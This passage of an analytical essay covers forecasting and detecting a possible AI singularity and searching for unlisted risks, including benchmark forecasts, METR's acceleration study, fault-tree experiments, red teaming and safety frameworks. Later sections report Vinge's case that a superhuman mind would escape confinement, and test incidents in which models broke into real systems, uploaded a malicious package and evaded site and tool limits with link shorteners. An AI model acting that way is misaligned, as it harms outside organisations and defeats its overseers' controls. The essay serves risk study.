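Vinge's "opaque wall" rests on the idea that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. This is right about particular acts, such as Deep Blue's next move, but people can still predict how a chess match will turn out. In the usual rating system, where a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

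1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99, so the result gets easier to predict as the gap widens.

Vinge himself reasoned this way when he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought the readers would find a way out, given years of their own time. He was predicting that a superhuman mind would escape, without predicting how it would do so.

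The chess forecast works because people know that the program is designed to win and that the rules limit its moves. They might not know a superhuman AI's goals or all its options. Vinge's claim is therefore a good reason to distrust detailed stories about life after a singularity, especially if nobody knows the machines' goals.

Forecasters can put a date on a singularity without knowing how it would come about. In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people had failed to automate the design work behind further improvements. Processor clock speeds did stall in about 2005, but computing power per dollar kept growing, so this sign was ambiguous.

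### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
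| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50 percent on MATH until 2025. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been only about 5 percent. Steinhardt admitted his own predictions had been worse.

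A much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and nuclear policy or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the two groups would come to agree after arguing with each other, but they did not. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent.

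By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
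| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the results are closer to one surprise than four. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate.

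*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The tournament's results support this for language models, but not for technology in general. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

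Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend works well on such questions but always misses a break in the trend, so a high score is weak evidence that someone could foresee a singularity. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

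Later panels have made similar mistakes about AI. In a study the institute published in 2025, biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. They said it would rise to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most of them expected that to happen after 2030, but tests showed that a model released in April 2025 could already match such a team.

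In late 2025, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Six of these seven famous mathematics problems were still open, and the experts put the chance at 60 percent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents produced their result on one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

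The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of extinction lack the support that makes other forecasts useful. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and observation. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. The tournament showed that careful people's judgements can differ widely.

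They add that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 percent to each of a set of independent disasters and another gives 0.1 percent. Even if the first is right, the chance that none of 100 such disasters will happen is 37 percent. That chance falls to 5 percent with about 300 disasters, but extinction forecasts cannot be tested over a series of trials like this.

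Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to justify those restrictions to citizens who disagree, and that a number with no agreed basis is a poor justification.

One reply is that a government that does nothing about a risk still owes citizens a justification, because it is acting as if the risk were small or nothing could reduce it. Numbers at least make disagreement visible, since two people can both call a risk "low" when one means 1 percent and the other means one in a million. A policy may also be worth having at every estimate in the disputed range. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would mean about 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view, favouring policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible.

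The reply justifies comparing policies across a range of estimates, but it does not make any particular estimate reliable. The criticism is harder to answer for unknown routes. Tournament organizers could ask forecasters for the chance of a singularity from a cause missing from their list, but they could not resolve the question as "yes" until the singularity had happened and someone had worked out the cause.

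### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

People can also look for the effects of a singularity without knowing its cause. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for whether computing and AI were about to make economic growth accelerate sharply.

In his model, the answer depends on how easily businesses can replace labour with capital, especially computers and software. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, cheap capital can do more and more of the work, and growth can accelerate because an economy can produce capital far faster than it can add workers. If σ is below 1, the supply of labour limits growth.

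The difference shows up in incomes. If K is capital and L is labour, then in a simple version of the model the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to

(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capital receives 35 percent of income and that K/L grows by 10 percent a year for ten years, to 2.6 times its starting level. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2 and capital's share rises to about 39 percent. If σ is 0.8, the exponent is −0.25 and the share falls to about 30 percent. An observer could tell the two cases apart by measuring capital's share, without knowing which technology caused the change.

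Nordhaus ran seven tests of this general kind, mostly on United States data. Five were negative, including the test for accelerating productivity growth. Two were positive, because capital's share of income was rising and information technology was becoming a larger share of all capital. At recent rates, though, both shares would take about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

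That estimate of a century assumes that the trends will not speed up, which is the point in dispute. If capital's share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would take 100 years to go from 40 to 90 percent, but if the yearly rise started at half a point and doubled every decade, it would take about 34 years. Nordhaus's data also come from before the present AI boom, so his negative results are now weak evidence about the near future.

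His productivity test would detect almost any route that raised economic output. The test based on capital's share is narrower, because it assumes that machines replace workers. If biologists found a way to make people much more intelligent, wages might rise along with output, and capital's share might not change. National statistics also respond slowly. Feedback inside one laboratory could advance far before it visibly affected a national economy.

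### Measurements inside AI companies

Researchers with access to an AI company can look for acceleration much earlier. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

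The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

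Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of what METR reports on trust. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

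The result surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute half of progress, and the contribution from computing power has not changed, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling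 output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests that AI may have multiplied research labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress around the time reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models accounted for that acceleration, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later. In that case the speed-up would be a delayed effect of a known method, and AI's help with research would have played a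 smaller part. METR had much more data, including some it could not publish, so its attribution deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot settle the matter.

The shape of the line after the break also matters, because it can help distinguish a one-time increase in speed from continuing acceleration. On an index like this one, steady progress is a straight line. If the line becomes steeper and then stays straight, progress is faster but no longer accelerating, which is a rise in *a* in the growth equation. If *k* has become positive, the line should keep bending upwards. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's line looks roughly straight after the break, though the data are sparse. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a single jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. A year of data is not enough to choose between these curves.

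Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

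A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His remark and the October report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If research had become so much harder that people without AI would now progress at two-thirds of the old pace, AI that made them 1.5 times as productive would only restore the old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress that was not accelerating. A remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a company's measurements, though Google has an interest in how people read both.

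An unknown route to a singularity could in principle show up in either company's index, because benchmark scores rise whatever the cause, but it would be much harder to recognise. METR's central estimate is a speed-up of 0.9 above the old pace. If AI's help accounts for 80 percent of that, 0.18 remains for everything else, including reasoning training. The confidence interval for the whole speed-up runs from 0.5 to 1.8, so a small contribution from an unknown cause could not be distinguished from estimation error.

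Outsiders also can't tell whether the cause of a jump in capability is unknown to everyone or kept secret by the developer. *Over eight months of progress in two* looked for an explanation of the one that came with Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, but Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and would not share the details.

Both companies measure only their own models and research. Their measurements would not reveal a route through biology, or a patchwork AGI made of many companies' agents, because the signs would be quite different. The indexes may also become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When models already get nearly everything right on a benchmark, further improvement barely changes the score.

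### How much an alarm is worth

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that works as an alarm. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from extra computing power or other inputs. The threshold therefore covers a known route to acceleration, and a sudden acceleration that nobody could explain might not count.

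Even for that route, people disagreed about when Anthropic had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed it. Anthropic did not say it had met the threshold until 10 November, in an amended securities filing, and it based this on expected rather than observed progress.

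An alarm that responded to any unexplained acceleration would cover unknown routes to a singularity too, but it would often be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any given year that a singularity is getting under way, and the alarm goes off in 90 percent of the years when one is and 10 percent of the years when none is. Out of 1,000 such years, 10 would be real cases, and the alarm would catch 9 of them. It would also go off in 99 of the other 990 years, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8 percent, would be right.

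An 8 percent probability is still eight times the original 1 percent, and whether it is enough to act on depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting. If false alarms occurred in only 1 percent of ordinary years, an alarm would be right about 48 percent of the time. If a second alarm with the original error rates also went off, the probability would rise from 8 to 45 percent, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two indexes built from the same benchmarks would tend to be wrong at the same time.

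People can estimate the rate of false alarms from history. Technologies have often run far ahead of their trends without starting a singularity, as the jumps that AI Impacts collected show. The detection rate is harder to estimate, because nobody has a sample of unknown routes to test an alarm on. If the alarm went off in only 10 percent of the years when an unknown route was at work, the same as in ordinary years, the probability would stay at 1 percent whether or not the alarm went off.

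## Searching for risks that are on no list

An alarm can go off only after a danger has started, but people can also look for dangers beforehand by imagining them, testing for them, or reviewing records of things that went slightly wrong. They nearly always begin with a list of the dangers they already know, and psychologists have found that people who work from a list underestimate how much it leaves out.

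### Why a car will not start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment about cars that fail to start. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure, and asked them to divide 100 failed starts among the branches. One group saw six named causes and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of those six causes removed. The researchers told everyone that the named causes probably did not cover all possibilities.

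Students who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The table gives the average answers in percent, from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

| Cause | Full tree | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief | Tree without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
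| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Consistent answer for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of 100 failures to starting, ignition and mischief. When the researchers removed those branches, "all other problems" should have grown by 39, but it grew by only about 6, and the rest went to the battery, fuel system and engine. When they removed those three branches instead, it should have grown by 53 and grew by about 15. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason.

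Professional mechanics did better than the students but still underestimated the missing causes. When the tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, they gave "all other problems" 21.5 percent. Judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree, the figure should have been 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16 percent. However, the study included fewer than 30 mechanics.

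A forecaster who has listed the known routes to a singularity and left 2 percent for unknown ones may have made the same mistake. But she cannot correct it by multiplying her 2 percent by a factor from the experiment, because the researchers knew which branches they had removed. Nobody knows whether the list of routes is missing any, and if it is complete, even 2 percent is too high.

She can look for missing branches by asking about types of mistake instead of types of danger. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had overlooked a path to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people then built more on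 the flood plain, and the average yearly damage rose.

Each case suggests a question people can ask without having a particular danger in mind. After Browns Ferry, for example, engineers could look at any set of safeguards and ask what single event would disable them all. The same question applies to the bottlenecks that are supposed to prevent a singularity. If a single discovery could remove several of them, they offer less protection than their number suggests.

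### The unpacking effect

Adding branches to the tree causes a different error. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper) reports that splitting one branch into two made people think the same causes were more important.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around this effect in 1994. People put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their answers added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 percent when people judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a fuller description brings more reasons to mind.

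Spelling out the possibilities can make an estimate better or worse. In the death rates that Slovic and colleagues list, disease accounts for about 92 percent of deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide. Spelling out the causes of death therefore moved the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth and the estimate for unnatural causes further from it. The extra detail helps someone who has forgotten a danger, but it makes someone who already overestimates the danger overestimate it more.

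Vivid scenarios are especially likely to mislead, because people tend to judge an event as probable if they can easily imagine or remember it. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing a rare hazard may make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Scientists who drew attention to the remote dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, soon regretted it, because the scariest speculations got the most publicity. Two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers greatly overestimated the number of deaths from homicide, though the newspapers may have been following their readers' interests as well as shaping them.

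A detailed story is also less probable than a vaguer one that includes it. A bomb that spreads caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta is easier to picture than a radioactive bomb somewhere in the United States, but it is less likely.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method that uses vivid scenarios but leaves the job of judging them to people who did not write them. They call it dark speculation. Total risk in their model is the sum of the risks from unimagined, imagined and observed events. The work proceeds in rounds:

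1. An agency writes a detailed scenario of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency adds up the results and publishes the new total with the scenario.
5. The agency writes another scenario, and the process repeats.

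The agency could be a government body, a non-profit organisation or an insurance firm. Its scenario has to specify who acts, what they do and in what order. Ideally, it also includes a step at which a different action would have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway, exposing 5,000 passengers. One chance to intervene is during the conversation with the AI system, which could lead the authorities to check laboratories and warn passengers.

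To estimate the total, the agency multiplies the yearly rate λ of each kind of event by its average cost ξ and adds up the results:

expected yearly loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

Suppose an AI company has seen two kinds of loss, and a scenario then adds an attack on a power grid.

| Event | Times per year | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service failure (observed) | 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
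| Data theft (observed) | 0.5 | $40 million | $20 million |
| Attack on a power grid (imagined) | 0.005 | $4 billion | $20 million |

Adding the scenario raises the expected loss from $30 million to $50 million a year. The uncertainty grows much more. If each type of event has a fixed cost and events arrive independently, the variance is the sum of each type's rate times the square of its cost, so the standard deviation rises from about $29 million to $284 million. The attack would ruin a company that had set aside money only for the losses it had seen, even though that company would look prudent in 199 years out of 200.

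The gain is smaller if people would have thought of the attack anyway. Suppose an analyst who writes no scenarios has a 25 percent chance of including it. Her estimate will average $35 million, $15 million below the agency's. Carpenter and colleagues show that the advantage of formal speculation shrinks over time if such analysts get better at noticing dangers by themselves.

The underwriters' figures are the weak point because no such catastrophe has happened that could be used to check them. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated damage but assume that these average out to zero, which leaves the expected loss unchanged. The unpacking effect suggests that errors about vivid events may mostly be in the same direction. If the underwriters put the rate of grid attacks at once in 20 years instead of once in 200, the expected loss becomes $230 million.

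This danger is why there are two groups. Underwriters who had no part in writing a story can be sceptical of it and give it a rate close to zero. In the model, separating the groups helps only if the underwriters become sceptical enough as the stories become more extreme. They might not, since they read the same gripping text as everyone else, and 15 years of experience did not stop the mechanics from being misled by a diagram. A bare summary might protect them better, but Carpenter and colleagues want rich detail because it helps with estimating damage and finding places to intervene.

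The scenarios also must not overlap. If the agency writes a second scenario about the same grid attack with different attackers, adding its full expected loss may count part of the risk twice. The basic model treats events as independent, but one real disaster can cause another. A damaged power grid, for example, would affect transport and financial markets.

The agency should keep adding scenarios as long as the expected benefit of another one exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. That benefit depends on what the next scenario will contain, which nobody knows. If several teams worked separately, the agency could judge roughly when to stop by counting the scenarios that only one team had thought of, as in a missing-mass estimate.

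### What dark speculation leaves out

Carpenter and colleagues concede that the method never measures the risk from events nobody has imagined yet. The agency can therefore keep writing scenarios without learning how much of that risk remains.

They also warn that speculation may make analysts overconfident. An analyst who has worked through many scenarios may underestimate the remaining risk, which someone who has worked through none might assume is very large. The fault-tree experiment is a good reason to take this warning seriously. The agency's total could then be too high for the dangers it describes and too low for those it omits, and nobody could tell whether the errors cancelled out.

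Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. That is plausible for planning, since people can prepare for a danger once it has been described. It is less convincing for estimating total risk, because a greatly exaggerated scenario could distort the estimate more than omitting the scenario would.

Publishing the scenarios also carries risks. Attackers can read them, and an AI system with harmful aims might choose an action that people had not imagined and so were not watching for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for different groups to pool what they know.

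The method is better suited to disasters whose damage can be priced than to a singularity, which might turn out well. But one team could propose feedback loops that might cause runaway growth, and another could try to rule them out by looking for the weakest link in each. Ten quantities, such as computing power, energy output and the number of researchers, can form 45 loops of two links and 240 of three, and the first team could go through them all.

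This search could find new combinations of familiar things, like the one in Johansen and Sornette's population model, but not a loop that depends on something undiscovered. Before physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, for example, it could not have found Szilard's chain reaction, which depends on neutrons.

### Testing without a fixed list

Testers can also look for surprises in existing AI systems. In red teaming, they try to make a system misbehave, usually in ways they have chosen beforehand. In open-ended red teaming, they have no fixed list of harms and investigate whatever looks odd.

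Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety tests, and the two that looked for unforeseen behaviour both found some. In one, researchers had language models write the test questions and found new kinds of failure, including faults that got worse as models got larger. In the other, researchers put several AI agents together and found that they tended to go along with the group, which nobody would have seen by testing one agent. A larger group of tests uses automated methods, such as making many small changes to a prompt known to cause trouble. These mostly find new ways to produce a harm that the testers already had in mind.

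Yu and colleagues recommend that test developers widen the search by inviting outsiders to submit failures, adding the confirmed ones to later versions and crediting the people who found them. They also recommend stating what each test does not cover, which only 72 of the 210 do. Stating these limits would make it harder to mistake a good score for proof of safety, though it would not reveal an unknown danger.

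Even an open-ended search depends on what the testers think to try and whether they recognise a surprising result. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system may conceal some of its abilities. Luck also plays a part, since researchers found emergent misalignment by accident.

Automated auditing lets developers search far more material than people could read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources when the test ran inside its own sandbox, a closed environment for trying out software. It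 did find setup mistakes that models had used, though none of these compromised an outside system.

The monitors were looking for escapes and faulty setups, so we can learn little from these results about other kinds of surprise. An auditor can instead search for anything unusual, but must then sort through many harmless oddities.

Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog are meant instead to find concrete examples of dangers that people have so far discussed only in the abstract. In them, AI agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. With such examples, developers can measure how often similar things happen and build safeguards. This helps with dangers that already have a name, and it sometimes shows that a vague worry was several different problems.

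### Looking back through the records

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests because OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had unexpectedly got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of Anthropic's models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations.

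The models had been doing a standard exercise in breaking into computers. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

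The second search covered thousands of times as many records as the first but added only one incident. This suggests that the first search covered the right records for this kind of accident. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds, because a search of any size finds only what its designers chose to look for.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four categories of different problems, found in both the company's tests and its everyday use of its model Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state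 and local government agencies.

Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can check little of this assessment.

None of the four categories is a wholly new danger, since people have long worried that AI systems would work around restrictions. The methods, particularly the use of link shorteners, were probably harder to foresee. The reviews therefore seem to have found new paths to familiar problems, as most automated testing does. They are still valuable because developers can block a path only if they know about it or close off everything it leads to. Anthropic did the latter. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company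 cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This also prevents accidents of this kind that nobody has thought of.

Looking back works best for mishaps that leave a record and do little harm. It can give warning of an unprecedented catastrophe only if smaller versions happen first. A singularity might have such precursors, such as a feedback loop that briefly sped up progress in one laboratory and then died out. To find one, someone would have to keep records and think to look for an acceleration that had already ended.

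### Risk catalogues and models

Catalogues record the results of these searches for people who did not take part. Yu and colleagues mention the International AI Safety Report and other works that list harms ranging from bias to society-wide risks. Governments keep similar lists of other dangers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK's National Risk Register, which ranks threats, from pandemics to cyber attacks, by likelihood and impact.

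A catalogue helps with dangers that one group of specialists knows about and another has overlooked, but not with dangers nobody has described. A long catalogue may also create false confidence, as the fault tree did. Adding an "other" entry would not solve this, since the students had one and underused it.

Touzet and colleagues argue that a list of dangers needs scenarios to give a full picture of the risk and estimates to help weigh one danger against another. They find that published AI scenarios tend to cover one kind of risk and seldom trace the whole path from its source to the harm. Most published estimates measure what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they aim at and what defences they meet.

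Touzet and colleagues also looked at how the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries handle risk. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Such guarantees are hard to give for AI, because developers train today's models on data instead of specifying how each part should work. The researchers therefore want more research on provably safe AI systems.

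### What AI developers have committed to

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria, based partly on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

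No company scored above 10 percent on finding unknown risks, and almost all scored zero. A company scores zero if its framework does not mention the subject and 10 percent if it barely does. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks". None describes a process for discovering new categories of risk. On most other criteria, a company could improve by copying its best competitors, but no company does this well enough to be worth copying.

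The way companies choose which risks to cover makes this worse. OpenAI and Meta publish conditions that a risk must meet, such as being plausible and measurable. These conditions are sensible for deciding which known risks to track, but no one can measure a risk that hasn't been described. Cohere leaves out risks from AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, partly because the studies of these risks lack clear theoretical models. A rule like that also excludes dangers that people have named but not yet modelled.

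Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a low score does not prove that a company never looks for new risks. For example, Anthropic had described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but earned no credit for it, because a research paper is not a commitment to continue. The reviewers deliberately set a high standard, and their scores involve judgement. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding about unknown risks, because it rests mainly on whether the documents mention the subject at all.

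The scores do not cover the separate compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025 or the new version of its main safety policy published in February 2026, because both came out after the assessment.

California now requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish one of these frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty could discourage ambitious promises, such as a promise to look for unknown risks, because a company could be fined for breaking them.

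Companies have less freedom to decide what their frameworks contain under the European Union's code of practice. Developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and Touzet and colleagues note that the code explicitly calls for them to model systemic risks. It also calls for their evaluations to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

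## Deciding when the list of risks is incomplete

Governments and companies have to decide how fast to develop AI long before anyone has finished looking for its dangers. Decision theorists' usual rules for choosing under uncertainty start from a table of every option and every outcome, but that table leaves out any danger nobody has described.

### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose a government can let AI development go ahead at full speed, slow it down or stop it. It considers two outcomes, ordinary growth and runaway growth, and gives each combination of choice and outcome an invented score. Even stopping scores below zero if growth runs away, because developers in other countries might carry on.

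| Option | Growth stays ordinary | Growth runs away | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | −50 | 45 |
| Cautious progress | 8 | −10 | 5 |
| Stopping | 0 | −5 | 10 |

To find an option's expected value, the government multiplies each score by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. If p is the chance that growth runs away, the expected values are

full speed: 10 − 60p

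cautious progress: 8 − 18p

stopping: −5p

Caution scores higher than full speed when 42p is more than 2, so when p is above about 4.8 percent. Stopping scores higher than caution when 13p is more than 8, so when p is above about 61.5 percent. Anyone whose credence is between those figures can choose caution without an exact estimate. On these scores, an alarm that was right 8 percent of the time would justify slowing down but not stopping.

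A government that distrusts all such probabilities can use minimax regret instead. Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score available for the same outcome. If growth runs away, the best available score is −5, so full speed has a regret of 45. The government would choose caution, which has the smallest maximum regret, at 5. Under another rule, maximin, the government compares only the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. It would then stop, since −5 is better than −10 or −50, even if the chance of a runaway were one in a billion.

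### Adding an outcome nobody listed

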